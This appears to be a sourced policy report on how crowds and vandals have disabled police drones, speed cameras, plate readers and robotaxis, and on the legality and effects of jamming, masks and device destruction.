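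The Israeli army lost two camera drones and said that no secret information was lost with them. Israel appears to have bought "hundreds" of commercial drones in 2017, so two would be at most 1 per cent of that purchase. If the army described their missions correctly, neither drone was dropping gas. The United Nations (2018) reported that Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones that same day and also fired live ammunition. Bellingcat found pictures that people said showed a downed tear-gas drone, but the pictures do not show what brought it down.

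On a later Friday, the army lost another drone that was filming the demonstrators. Arutz Sheva, an Israeli news site, reported that someone had shot it down but did not say with what weapon. Some people in Gaza had guns, so whoever shot it down may have been armed.

The 4 May protest was the first of the Friday protests at which no protester died. The loss of two drones probably wasn't the reason. Turnout was the lowest so far, and the wind carried Israeli tear gas up to 700 yards from the fence, which drove many people away. The army also said it had been learning from week to week. Medics still counted about 82 people with gunshot wounds.

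Most of the deaths came later. Gaza's health ministry had registered at least 45 by early May. *The UN Independent Commission of Inquiry on the 2018 Gaza protests* reports that 189 Palestinians had died at the demonstrations by the end of the year, 183 of them killed by Israeli forces with live ammunition. Live fire wounded another 6,106. Soldiers with rifles did nearly all of the killing and did not need drones to do it. The protests ended in December 2019 with the blockade still in place and no right of return.

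### The farmers' protest at Shambhu

The Indian case was more successful, at least for an afternoon. In February 2024 thousands of farmers from Punjab set out for Delhi to demand a legally guaranteed minimum price for 23 crops, along with pensions and loan cancellation. Police in the neighbouring state of Haryana stopped them at Shambhu, where the highway crosses the state line. The police had put up concrete walls and barbed wire, dug pits in the side roads, and brought devices that made a deafening noise.

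Haryana's police also had drones that dropped tear gas. According to The News Minute, they were reportedly the first police in India to use them. India's Border Security Force had developed the drone in 2022 and had not sold it to any state police force, which suggests that Haryana did not have many, though none of the newspaper accounts gives a number.

On 14 February farmers flew kites at the drones to tangle their rotors. Farmer Bhupinder Singh told the Indian newspaper The Tribune (2024) that young people had brought the kites to celebrate Basant, a spring festival, and that the wind happened to be blowing towards the police. "Suddenly, we thought why not counter drones with kite strings," he said. The Tribune reported that there were hundreds of kites and that the police, sensing a threat to the drones, withdrew them to their own side of the line.

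The Irish Times goes further, reporting scores of kites and many drones falling to the ground. That detail seems to come from the protesters, and The Tribune mentions only a withdrawal. Withdrawing the drones would have made sense even if no kite had touched one, because the strings could have made them crash.

The kites may not have been the only reason Haryana's police withdrew the drones. Showkat Ahmed Parray, the senior official of Patiala district in Punjab, wrote to his counterpart in Haryana and asked him not to use drones to drop shells on farmers inside Punjab. This gave the police a political reason to withdraw the drones as well as a practical one. The letter is also the best official evidence that the drones had crossed the state border. The timing suggests the kites mattered, and The Tribune credits them, but without the police's account it is hard to say how much each reason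 counted.

After the withdrawal, the farmers stayed at Shambhu but did not get past it. Haryana's police still had walls, water cannon and ordinary tear gas, and the authorities took what The Irish Times calls preventive action against the kite-flyers. The farmers were better prepared than most crowds would be, because they had their own ways of coping with the gas and many were retired soldiers. In December 2024 small groups tried several times to set out for Delhi on foot, and Haryana's police turned them back with tear gas.

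The camp lasted thirteen months. On 19 March 2025 police detained the farmers' leaders as they returned from talks with government ministers, then cleared the tents and reopened the highway. The officers came from Punjab, whose official had objected to the drones a year earlier. The farmers went home without the price guarantee.

Haryana's police wanted to keep the farmers away from Delhi, and a camp on the far side of a concrete wall served that purpose well enough. The kites therefore should not be credited with the camp lasting thirteen months.

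### Tirana, 2026

The most recent case is in Albania, where people have protested against Prime Minister Edi Rama's government since May 2026. The protests began over a planned luxury resort on an Adriatic island. Students joined in September, and the crowds now want Rama to resign. Some protesters have thrown stones and firebombs, so the movement has not always been unarmed.

On 31 October a drone filming the crowd came down on the main boulevard of Tirana, Albania's capital. Zëri's *Protestuesit në Tiranë rrëzojnë dronin e policisë, vendosin tela gomëshpues* (2026), a newspaper report from neighbouring Kosovo, says protesters hit the drone with excellent aim, but says only that people suspected it was the police's. Gashi's joking account, *Rrëzohet droni i policisë, efektivët ndërhyjnë me “mish e shpirt”* (2026), says the drone belonged to the police but does not say that anyone hit it.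 It may simply have failed.

Protesters walked up to the fallen drone, and the police recovered it using a large force, water cannon and tear gas. If the protesters did bring it down, they gained a few minutes without that camera, but everyone nearby was exposed to tear gas.

Four weeks later, on 28 November, Albania's Independence Day, thousands of people clashed with police near the prime minister's office. *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (Sula, 2026) reports that the police used drones to drop tear gas on demonstrators for the first time, but *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026), a report in the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje, attributes the claim to posts and videos on social media.

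One of these drones seems to have come down the same day. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* describes a photograph of equipment from a fallen drone that had reportedly been dropping gas. A label on the equipment reads Specrys, the name of an Israeli company that makes such systems. The photograph is decent evidence that a gas-dropping drone was there, but the newspaper does not say what brought it down. It asked when the police acquired the equipment, how many such systems they had, and which protocol authorised dropping gas on a crowd that included journalists and passers-by.

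Drones apparently dropped tear gas again the next day. Koha.net, a news site in Kosovo, reported it under the headline *Përshkallëzohet protesta në Tiranë, hidhet gazlotjsellës nga droni* (2026). A Ukrainian agency report, УНН's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026), says that the police "probably" used drones on 29 November, citing videos from social media, and notes that there was no official confirmation yet. If these accounts are right, losing a drone on the 28th did not stop the police from using others a day later.

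Local media counted 61 injured, according to УНН. OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026) reports that one protester was in hospital in a critical condition after the weekend. Neither figure separates drone injuries from others.

BalkanWeb's *Kush urdhëroi përdorimin e forcës?* reports that Albania's Ombudsman has since asked the Tirana police to preserve their recordings of 28 November, including radio traffic and footage from body cameras and drones. The footage might show how the drones were used, if the police keep it and hand it over. It might also show the faces of people who threw things at the drones. Rama has said he does not intend to leave office, which was the protesters' main demand.

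### Why these drones were within reach

The three cases can show what sort of drone a crowd is able to reach, but not how often crowds succeed, because newspapers report downed drones and rarely mention those that return undamaged. Military estimates from Ukraine can at least suggest how often drones fail.

The drones flew low. In Gaza this is well documented for the tear-gas drone, which flew at 10 to 20 metres, and for the two that hovered near the kites. At Shambhu the drones must have been low because kite strings threatened them. They were also slow, since a drone has to stay nearly still for much of its flight to aim a grenade or hold a steady picture. The sky above the large crowd was open, so many people could try to hit a drone at once, and it did not matter that nearly all of them missed.

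Kites and smoke depend on the wind, which makes them hard to plan a protest around. At Shambhu the wind helped by carrying the kites towards the police. In Gaza on 4 May it blew the wrong way, so the fire kites mostly failed and the smoke from burning tyres, which protesters used as cover from snipers, drifted behind them.

A crowd would have little chance against a camera drone that flew higher. A zoom lens lets the operator follow people from well beyond the reach of a stone or a kite. The drones in Gaza flew low only because they were used for more than filming, and an authority that only wants pictures has little reason to risk flying low.

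Tear gas is harder to drop accurately and safely from a greater height. A canister dropped from 15 metres lands after about 1.7 seconds at roughly 60 kilometres an hour. From 100 metres, ignoring air resistance, it takes 4.5 seconds and lands at almost 160 kilometres an hour, with nearly seven times the energy. The wind has longer to push it off course, and it could kill someone it hits on the head. Unless police care about neither accuracy nor injuries, they have to fly a gas drone fairly close to the crowd, at least with the simple canisters in these reports.

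Police with a larger fleet could more easily accept losing drones. Haryana's police had a new drone and probably few copies of it, and they gave way to a threat that would have been weaker if they had had fifty more in reserve. Ukraine and Russia keep launching FPV drones even though most miss, because replacements are cheap. Several drones arriving from different sides would also divide the crowd's attention, and while people dealt with one, the others would keep filming or dropping gas.

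Autonomy helps a drone less against string than against jamming, because string can still foul its rotors. But the withdrawal at Shambhu was a decision, presumably by officers who could see the kites and did not want to answer to their superiors for broken drones. Software could make the same decision only if someone had programmed it to put preserving the drone ahead of completing the mission.

In all three places, the drones were also a small part of the force the crowd faced. Removing them did not remove the police's water cannon in Tirana, the police wall across the road in Haryana, or the soldiers' rifles at the Gaza fence.

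## What happened when people disabled automated enforcement in large numbers?

People have disabled thousands of fixed cameras, while crowds have brought down only a handful of police drones. Speed cameras and number-plate readers stand unguarded on poles all night, and one person can disable one alone. In four large campaigns, people attacked speed cameras in France in 2018–19 and in Toronto in 2025, London's pollution-charge cameras in 2023, and Flock number-plate readers across the United States in 2026.

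France and London kept their cameras. Ontario, the province that includes Toronto, banned its speed cameras, and hundreds of American towns and counties have dropped their plate readers. Governments dropped the cameras where voters or a powerful politician wanted them gone. The scale of the damage does not explain which places dropped them, and damage seems to have been decisive only in a few small places.

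### How many cameras did people disable?

On 1 July 2018 the French government cut the speed limit on most two-way rural roads from 90 to 80 kilometres an hour. Many rural drivers thought this was a tax in disguise, and some began attacking speed cameras that summer. The attacks multiplied after mid-November, when the "yellow vest" protests against fuel taxes began. In January 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that vandals had put about 60 per cent of some 3,200 fixed cameras out of action. By 1 March he was saying that 75 per cent had been damaged, according to The Connexion's *France speed camera damage ‘cost €660m and death rise’*.

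Attackers disabled about 2,400 cameras in the eight months after the limit changed, an average of 9 in every 100 each month. The winter rate must have been much higher. Some attackers only covered a camera while others burned it out, so the total includes cameras that needed cleaning and cameras that needed replacing.

London uses cameras that read number plates to enforce the Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ), which charges drivers of older, more polluting vehicles £12.50 a day. Mayor Sadiq Khan extended the zone to the whole of Greater London on 29 August 2023. *Met Police reveal nearly 1,000 ULEZ cameras have been stolen or damaged*, from the motoring organisation RAC, reports that police counted 987 cameras stolen or damaged in seven months. Thieves took 220 of them, and damage stopped the other 767 from recording. The expansion had required about 2,700 new cameras, so the monthly losses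 equalled about 5% of that number. Including the older cameras in inner London would lower the rate.

The attacks became more frequent once the charge applied. Police recorded 510 such crimes from April to August, according to ITV News' *Ulez opponents start vandalising camera vans*. If the seven-month count also began in April, the remaining 477 came in September and October, at more than double the earlier monthly rate.

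Jones and Casey (2025) reported in *Ontario Premier Doug Ford threatens to do away with automated speed cameras* that Toronto had logged 800 incidents of speed camera vandalism in 2025 by 9 September. The city had run 75 cameras for years and planned to add 75 more by the end of the year. The total comes to about 130 incidents a month per 100 cameras if 75 were in place, or about 65 if all 150 were, so vandals must have hit many cameras repeatedly. But an incident may be anything from graffiti to a felled pole, so we cannot tell from these figures what share of the cameras was out of service.

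The American cameras do a different job. A Flock reader photographs every passing vehicle and adds its plate, time and place to a database that police in other towns can often search. The company says its clients use roughly 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities (Walsh, 2026, *Law enforcement agencies report widespread ALPR vandalism*). Anderson (2026) reviewed local news for *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* and found vandalism in at least 36 states. The number of states shows how far the attacks have spread but not how common they are, since a state with one broken camera counts as much as a state with fifty.

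A better measure comes from Dallas, where police had recorded 25 damaged cameras out of about 670, according to FOX 4's *Flock camera damaged in North Oak Cliff*. They had been tracking cases for about five months (Simpson, 2026, *Flock cameras face growing backlash across Texas counties*), so the rate was less than 1 in 100 a month. If Dallas were typical, Americans would be damaging about 900 Flock cameras a month, but no published national count exists to check this against.

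Small towns can lose all their cameras at once. In Winona, Minnesota, a patrol officer noticed a fallen pole on a Saturday night and checked the city's other cameras. Thieves had taken all eight, and none had sent data for 24 hours.

The benefit to drivers depends on how many cameras are out of service at a time, which is roughly the damage rate multiplied by the repair time. At London's average damage rate, a contractor who repairs every camera within two weeks keeps about 97 in 100 working. At France's average rate, a three-month repair backlog would leave more than a quarter out of service.

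London's charge was also hard to escape because one camera sighting a day was enough to trigger it. If nobody had repaired any of the 987 cameras, 37 per cent of the new ones would have been out of action. Even then, a driver who passed five cameras would have evaded them all less than 1 per cent of the time (0.37⁵ ≈ 0.007), assuming the damage was spread evenly. Someone who drove only around one badly hit suburb would have had a better chance. In France, each broken speed camera ended enforcement on a stretch of road, because a speed camera catches drivers only where it stands.

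### What did the damage cost?

The French road-safety authority estimated repairs at €60 million and lost fines at €300 million, according to The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised*. The repairs average about €25,000 per damaged camera. The €660 million in The Connexion's headline is missing revenue, made up of €209 million in 2018 and a possible €455 million in 2019. Drivers kept the money that the treasury lost in fines, so the main losses for the country as a whole were the repairs and any extra crashes.

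The cost of the London damage is not public. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the ULEZ, published its hardware spending up to August 2023 but refused to give later figures. It argued that it now spent almost nothing on camera hardware except to deal with vandalism, so attackers could tell from the total how much harm they had done. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, accepted this argument in its *Decision notice* (2025). TfL also told the regulator that campaigners kept a live database of the cameras and their condition, and that more official data would make it more accurate.

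Public American figures for the cost of a lost camera are inconsistent. Faribault, Minnesota, expected to pay about $800 for a stolen camera and $50 for cables, while Roepel (2026), in *This Town Had $24,000 Worth Of Flock Cameras Disappear Overnight*, puts Winona's loss at $3,000 per camera. Winona also lost the poles, which may explain some of the gap. Tsui (2026) explains in *Who's Responsible When Flock Cameras Get Damaged?* that taxpayers ultimately pay, either directly or through a protection plan that Flock sells.

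At these prices, 900 broken cameras a month would cost $9 million to $32 million a year. Flock's annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The repair costs are therefore too small to threaten the company, although the damage may matter more to a sheriff with six cameras and a tight budget.

### How did the authorities respond?

France built a tougher camera that sits on a four-metre post, out of easy reach, and officials expected it to withstand vandals. Installation began in early summer 2019. By late August, attackers had damaged or burned 8 of the 14 in the southern département of Aude. In Savoie, in the Alps, attackers burned one and damaged two of a planned six before the cameras were fully working.

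Transport for London (TfL) sent out camera vans to cover for the broken cameras. Opponents blocked the vans' cameras and let down their tyres, and more than 4,000 people joined a Facebook group that encouraged members to report where they saw the vans. Vans are harder to find than fixed cameras, but they need drivers, and camera crews had also become targets. TfL described threats and abuse against its staff. In September 2024 a court gave a suspended sentence to someone who had threatened the contractors who maintain the cameras and had urged others to destroy the equipment.

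Police in Oviedo, Florida, put up a decoy Flock camera. When a man broke it, they charged him with three felonies, 404 Media reported. The arrest report implies that he could face the heavier charges because he believed the decoy was an expensive real camera. The city ordered its real Flock cameras removed in August 2026.

Most attackers seem to escape arrest. London police had made five arrests and brought two charges by the time they had counted 987 attacked cameras. Of the Minnesota agencies that told Walsh about damage in the summer of 2026, only Faribault's had arrested anyone. In France, destroying a speed camera carries up to five years in prison and a €100,000 fine, and an official said that every attack led to an investigation. But the maximum penalty is weak evidence of how many people the courts convicted.

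The people American police do catch face serious charges. A Virginia man is accused of destroying 13 cameras between April and October 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Can Reportedly Access Flock Surveillance Cameras*. The Faribault suspect faces a felony charge of interfering with emergency communications. A Tennessee sheriff's office alleges that an independent candidate for Congress shot four cameras, one near a church with worshippers inside.

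A plate reader may also record the person who attacks it. Detectives in Waterford, Michigan, found that one damaged camera had photographed the suspect's car and number plate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Americans are destroying license-plate cameras as surveillance backlash grows* (2026). The public sometimes sympathises with the accused. Facebook users offered joking alibis for a 20-year-old arrested in West Virginia, and donors gave the Tennessee candidate more than $13,000 for his defence.

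### Why did some cameras go and others stay?

| Campaign | Network | Damage per 100 cameras a month | Cost | Official response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018–19 | About 3,200 | 9 | €60 million in repairs | Repairs, taller cameras | Cameras stayed |
| London, 2023 | About 2,700 new cameras | 5 | Secret | Repairs, camera vans | Charge stayed |
| Toronto, 2025 | 75 to 150 | 65 to 130 incidents | Unknown | City planned more cameras | Province banned them |
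| United States, 2026 | About 120,000 Flock cameras | Under 1 in Dallas, unknown nationally | About $850 to $3,000 per camera | Arrests, new limits on data use | Hundreds of local cancellations |

The French government rebuilt its damaged cameras, while American cities gave theirs up after less damage, so the amount of damage did not decide these disputes. France did give way on the speed limit, with a December 2019 law that allowed départements to go back to 90 kilometres an hour. But by then the yellow vests had filled streets and roundabouts for months and had also forced Macron to drop a fuel-tax rise, so the damage to cameras was at most part of the reason.

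In May 2024, Londoners who opposed the expansion could vote for a Conservative who had promised to scrap it, but Khan won a third term. TfL had said that vandalism would not stop the scheme, and after the election no one with the power to end it wanted to.

Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called speed cameras a cash grab and said that if cities did not get rid of them, he would. From 14 November 2025 his government barred municipalities across the province from issuing tickets with them. Municipalities had installed more than 700 of the cameras, most of them outside Toronto. The Government of Ontario's official explanation, *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*, says that tickets are expensive and reach drivers weeks after the offence. It cites 30,000 tickets in three weeks in Vaughan, whose mayor had already dropped the cameras, and does not mention vandalism.

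Toronto had planned to double its camera network despite the attacks, so they had not persuaded the city to abandon it. The attacks may have influenced the timing, since Ford made his threat on the day the city reported that vandals had cut down several more cameras. But Ford already disliked the cameras and had the power to overrule the cities, which is enough to explain his actions.

The American case is harder to interpret because many separate bodies made decisions. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, listed 284 local governments that had cancelled contracts between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. It gives short reasons for most of the cancellations, repeatedly citing privacy, residents' complaints, police misuse, data sharing and cost. Only about three entries mention vandalism or theft: Greenport in New York, King William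 County in Virginia, and St. Louis County in Minnesota, where thieves took half the cameras.

The list somewhat understates the effect of damage. It attributes the removal in Burnet County, Texas, to public backlash, but FOX 7 Austin's *Burnet County takes down fixed Flock cameras after 2 get damaged* reports that the sheriff's office announced the removal in a memo that mentioned two incidents of damage. In Bandera, also in Texas, residents repeatedly cut the cameras down and the city replaced them three times, according to COURIER Texas, but the Institute mentions only months of public opposition. Officials may also prefer to say they listened to residents than that they gave in to vandals. Even if damage caused ten times as many cancellations as the list shows, it would account for only about a tenth of the total.

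A series of scandals explains more. Authorities have brought charges or accusations against at least 50 officers for misusing plate readers, in some cases to stalk former partners. A Texas sheriff's office used the camera network to look for a woman it suspected of having an abortion, and immigration officers gained access through local police. Liberals and conservatives both found reasons to object. AP's *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026) reports that by September 2026 candidates of both parties were campaigning against the cameras.

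Ninety jurisdictions ended contracts in August 2026, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot (2026). Vandalism was spreading in the same months, but it may not have caused the cancellations, since the same anger could lead some people to attack cameras and others to speak at council meetings. Lago Vista, a strongly pro-Trump town near Austin, voted unanimously to end its contract after residents spoke out.

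State governments then intervened. In August Texas froze its funding for Flock cameras, after helping to install at least 3,200 of them by The Texas Tribune's count. Four days later Florida issued a one-page memo giving agencies 30 days to remove every plate reader from its state highways, according to The Next Web's *Florida and Texas both moved against Flock cameras in a single week*. Several Florida counties and towns cancelled their contracts as a direct result, and the memo probably led to the removal of more cameras in the state than vandals had taken down.

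### Did the cancellations shrink the network?

Flock says it is still growing. A spokeswoman told reporters that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one, but she gave no totals, so the claim is hard to judge. An anti-surveillance group counted 165 cancellations in roughly the first eight months of the year. Ten times that number would be remarkable growth for a company in this much trouble: 1,650 new communities, equal to more than a quarter of Flock's existing customers.

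The ratio may be so high because Flock's count of "nonrenewals" leaves out early terminations, in which a town ends its contract before the renewal date. Most of the cancellations on the Institute's list are of this kind. The statement also predates most of the autumn's losses, including about 30 in the first three weeks of October.

When customers leave, the product also becomes less useful to those who remain, because much of its value comes from searching other towns' cameras. Richmond, Virginia, will let its contract expire in 2027, and its mayor said the tool had become "less useful" as other local governments left. Vandalising a camera also reduces what other towns can search, but only until someone replaces it.

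Cancelling a contract does not always end the surveillance. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 but hired Axon to run its plate readers, with new rules on keeping data and sharing it with federal authorities. WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* reports that other vendors also see a chance to win business. The Institute's count of 284 withdrawals excludes places that only changed supplier.

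In Harris County, Texas, the sheriff manages 20 networks with 480 cameras in total, but the county cannot vote to remove most of the networks because they belong to neighbourhood associations, utility districts and similar bodies. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* that some Flock cameras have stayed in service after towns cancelled, and police departments have had to unplug or remove them themselves.

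The backlash has also changed how Flock runs the cameras that remain. In August it cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and began to require a case number for each search. Customers can still choose a longer period, and Dallas police plan to keep their data for a year. Flock is also moving into drones, gunshot detection and video, so it may offer drones to towns that get rid of their cameras. More than half of its new revenue now comes from products other than plate readers.

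### Did disabling cameras make the roads more dangerous?

Supporters of speed cameras argue that breaking them kills people. In February 2019, when most French cameras were damaged, 253 people died on the roads of mainland France, 37 more than in February 2018. The road-safety authority blamed the damage, according to Mediapart's *'Yellow vests' blamed for rise in road deaths by wrecking speed cameras*. Macron drew the same connection, and an opinion article in The Local blamed the yellow vests for more than 100 deaths.

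A single month of data can't support that claim. If road deaths occurred independently, two otherwise identical months would differ by 37 or more deaths about one time in eleven. February 2019 was also exceptionally sunny, which may have put more cyclists on the road. Laurent Carnis, a road-safety researcher, said the destruction "without doubt" had a negative effect, but that measuring it required accounting for every other influence.

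Cerema's *Lowering the speed limit to 80 km/h* (2020), a longer evaluation done for the government, further complicates the argument. It covers July 2018 to December 2019, the same period in which cameras were broken. On roads outside towns, excluding motorways, where the new limit mostly applied, there were 331 fewer deaths than expected from the 2013–17 average, while deaths on other roads stayed level. Average speeds fell by 3.3 kilometres an hour where the limit had changed.

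The damage therefore did not cancel out the benefit of the lower limit. Working cameras might still have saved more lives, since 58 per cent of car drivers were exceeding 80 kilometres an hour in December 2019, but the study did not test that. The broken cameras probably caused some extra deaths, but nobody has a reliable number.

The evidence from Ontario is better, though it concerns speed rather than deaths. After the ban, Brampton, a city near Toronto, kept its 185 cameras running to count vehicles without issuing tickets, so the same devices measured traffic in the same places with only the threat of a fine removed. Steeves reports in *Feeling the need for speed* that the number of vehicles travelling more than 11 kilometres an hour over the limit rose from 31,581 to 71,258 in the first week, an increase of 125 per cent.

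A residents' group on Parkside Drive in Toronto reported a still larger increase, with 235 per cent more vehicles doing at least 60 km/h in a 40 km/h zone in early 2026 than a year before. The group had campaigned for safer driving there, but the figure came from the city's speed sign. These results are consistent with an earlier study by Toronto's SickKids hospital and Toronto Metropolitan University, which found that cameras cut the number of speeding vehicles in school zones by 45 per cent.

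Faster traffic kills more pedestrians, so the ban will probably lead to more deaths unless the replacements work. Ontario has set aside $210 million for measures such as speed bumps, roundabouts and police enforcement. The government points out that a speed bump slows drivers immediately, while a ticket arrives weeks later. Speed bumps also don't fine drivers or record their number plates.

Police say plate readers help them find stolen cars, missing people and violent suspects, and one preliminary study suggests the readers deter car theft. Three youths fired shots at 12 places around Austin after the city had given up its Flock cameras. Police1's *Austin mayor, top cop* reports, citing Flock, that police in neighbouring Manor used their Flock cameras to identify the suspects' vehicles. Austin's mayor asked the city to reconsider. Manor ended its own contract in September 2026 because its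 police chief thought the public's distrust outweighed the benefit.

One California police department found in 2024 that 71 per cent of the alerts it received from Flock's cameras were based on misread plates. That figure covers only alerts, which a tiny share of plates trigger, so it is not the cameras' overall error rate. But a bad alert can lead officers to stop an innocent driver at gunpoint, so a broken camera can also prevent harm.

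### Stopping a robotaxi with a traffic cone

People can stop some machines without damaging them. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Cruise and Waymo. The cars stopped and stayed put until someone removed the cone, because their software was designed to halt when it could not interpret the surroundings. This is a sensible rule for a taxi, since a stationary car rarely hurts anyone, but it lets anyone who can confuse the sensors stop the car.

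The activists wanted to influence a vote by the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises driverless passenger services. On 10 August the commissioners voted three to one to let both companies charge for rides at any hour throughout the city. In October Cruise lost its permit to operate without drivers, for reasons unrelated to the cones. One of its cars had dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the state's motor vehicle department said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles.

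Designers could program an enforcement machine to back away, call a human operator or carry on, rather than stop, when it cannot interpret its surroundings. A drone could climb and keep filming, and a fixed camera does not move anyway. Wheeled robots that patrol among pedestrians, such as those in Hangzhou, are more like robotaxis, because their owners presumably do not want them to run people over. An authority that cared less about injuries could remove the rule that makes these robots easy to stop.

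## Which of these means are open to people without arms?

Soldiers, researchers, protesters and vandals have all made machines fail, but few of their methods would suit an ordinary unarmed person who wants to avoid prison. The table compares the methods by cost, skill and supplies needed, legality, exposure of the user, and number of people protected.

| Means | Cost | Skill and supply | Lawful for the public? | Exposes the user? | Whom it protects |
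|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | High if it has to cover a crowd | Some skill, a power source, frequent replacement | No | Yes, by its own signal | People nearby, but it may cut off their phones |
| Spoofing | High | Expert | No | Yes, by its own signal | Hardly anyone |
| Decoys | Low | Little | Usually | Little | Hardly anyone, since police look for particular people |
| Computed patterns | Low to wear, high to design | Computing skill, preferably a copy of the model | Usually | Somewhat, because people notice them | The wearer, some of the time |
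| Physical obstruction (masks, covered plates, shelter) | Very low | None | Shelter yes, masks in most places, covered plates no | Yes, where there is a ban | One person or car, or everyone under a roof |
| Wrecking devices | Little money, possibly prison | Little for a fixed camera, luck for a drone | No | Yes | Everyone the device watches, until someone replaces it |

No method does well on every test. Most lawful methods protect only one person at a time, and it is a crime to use most of those that could protect a crowd. Shelter is the main exception because it is legal and hides everyone inside, but people have to leave it to march.

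### Jamming and spoofing

A jammer is expensive to keep effective because drone makers keep changing frequencies. Spoofing takes more expertise, and a police pilot watching the video would probably notice it.

Jamming and spoofing are both crimes in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio, warns that federal law bans the use, marketing and sale of jammers, with no exemption for use in a person's own home or car. Offenders risk large fines, prison and the loss of their equipment. A separate criminal law protects satellite signals, including GPS. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists it among the laws that jamming or spoofing a drone may break.

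In Britain, section 68 of the *Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006* makes it a crime to use any apparatus for the purpose of interfering with radio communications. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to Ofcom's *Rules on using radio equipment* (2023). Owning a jammer was still legal in April 2026, when the government asked the public whether to ban that too. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Possession of radiofrequency jammers and the relevant legal framework* (2026) explains that the authorities can seize jammers but struggle to prove that anyone used them. Australia already bans both possession and use, with narrow exemptions, according to *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

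A jammer also gives away its user, because it works by transmitting. In May 2013, sheriff's deputies in Florida interviewed a man and seized his phone jammer, which had disturbed a mobile network for everyone in range (FCC, 2014). The next day, the network's operator confirmed that the interference with its towers had stopped.

### Decoys, patterns and masks

A dummy in a window is cheap and normally legal, unless its owner uses it to trick the police into an emergency response. But it does little to hinder police who are looking for a particular person.

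Patterned clothing is also usually legal, and it is cheap once someone has designed the pattern, but a wearer cannot know whether it works on a particular police drone. Using the umbrella that draws consumer drones closer would probably carry harsher legal consequences, at least if the drone crashed, because US law forbids destroying or seizing aircraft.

A mask needs no computation, so governments that want to identify protesters have made laws against masks. The newest British law came into force on 29 June 2026. It lets a police inspector designate an area where a protest may take place if the protest is likely to involve crimes and the designation would help to prevent them. Anyone in the area who wears something to conceal their identity then risks a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both, according to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Under the older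 law, police could order people to remove their masks and could seize them, but the government complained that people put masks back on nearby.

According to the factsheet, a designation can last at most 48 hours. Liberty's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by a British civil-liberties group, gives 24 hours, perhaps because police can extend the first period. People who hide their faces for health, religious or work reasons have a defence, but Liberty warns that it helps only after an arrest or when prosecutors decide on a charge, so a woman in a niqab could still be arrested and have to explain herself afterwards. American mask laws vary by state.

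The law is stricter about covering number plates than about covering faces, because drivers must display a readable plate everywhere, not only near a protest. BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras* reports that Florida's legislators banned plate obstructions after some drivers began to shield their plates from Flock's cameras. British drivers must also keep their plates readable. A cover hides one car's plate from a camera, but any officer driving behind the car can see the cover.

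### Breaking drones and cameras

Breaking a fixed camera takes little money or skill and protects everyone who passes it until a contractor repairs it, as the campaigns in France and London showed. The main risk is legal. In Britain, breaking someone else's camera or drone is ordinarily criminal damage.

U.S. law gives drones extra protection because it treats them as aircraft. The federal ban on aircraft sabotage covers any aircraft in the special aircraft jurisdiction of the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Aircraft Sabotage (18 U.S.C. 32)*. Popular Science's *It Is A Federal Crime To Shoot Down A Drone, Says FAA* reports that the FAA has confirmed this includes drones.

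Prosecutors do use this law. In March 2025, Justin Kress shot at a drone that deputies in Lake County, Florida, were flying to watch his property. He pleaded guilty to attempting to destroy an aircraft, and in 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in federal prison and ordered him to pay $8,200, according to WFTV's *Ocala man receives 15-month prison sentence for shooting at police drone*.

In an earlier case from the same county, Wendell Goney got four years after he shot down a sheriff's drone in 2021. The charge was possessing a gun as a convicted felon, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida's *Multi-Convicted Felon Sentenced To Four Years In Federal Prison*, so his sentence is a worse guide to the penalty for downing a drone. His case is better evidence of the danger to other people, because the $29,000 drone crashed onto a metal roof and caught fire, as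 reported in AP's *A Florida man who shot down a law enforcement drone*. Both men used guns, but a stone or a kite string could also bring a drone down on a roof or a person.

### What police may do that others may not

These bans still apply to the public, but governments have been lifting them for the police. Until recently, American state and local police could not legally jam a drone either. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, lets trained state, local and tribal officers detect, take control of or destroy drones. It exempts those officers from the laws against wiretapping and destroying aircraft, according to Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026).

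The federal rules for using these powers appeared on 1 July 2026. An online course qualifies an officer to detect drones and warn their operators. To disable a drone, an officer must complete a two-week residential FBI course and use only approved types of technology. The officer must also judge that the drone poses a credible threat, respond proportionately, notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on the equipment and report the incident within 48 hours. According to an FCC order (2026), state and local agencies lose the authority at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews it.

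The day after the rules appeared, the FCC removed the remaining obstacles by giving the police temporary permission to transmit, letting companies import approved equipment and sell it to them, and declaring that officers acting under the Act would not be liable for jamming. The FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* (2026) summarises these steps.

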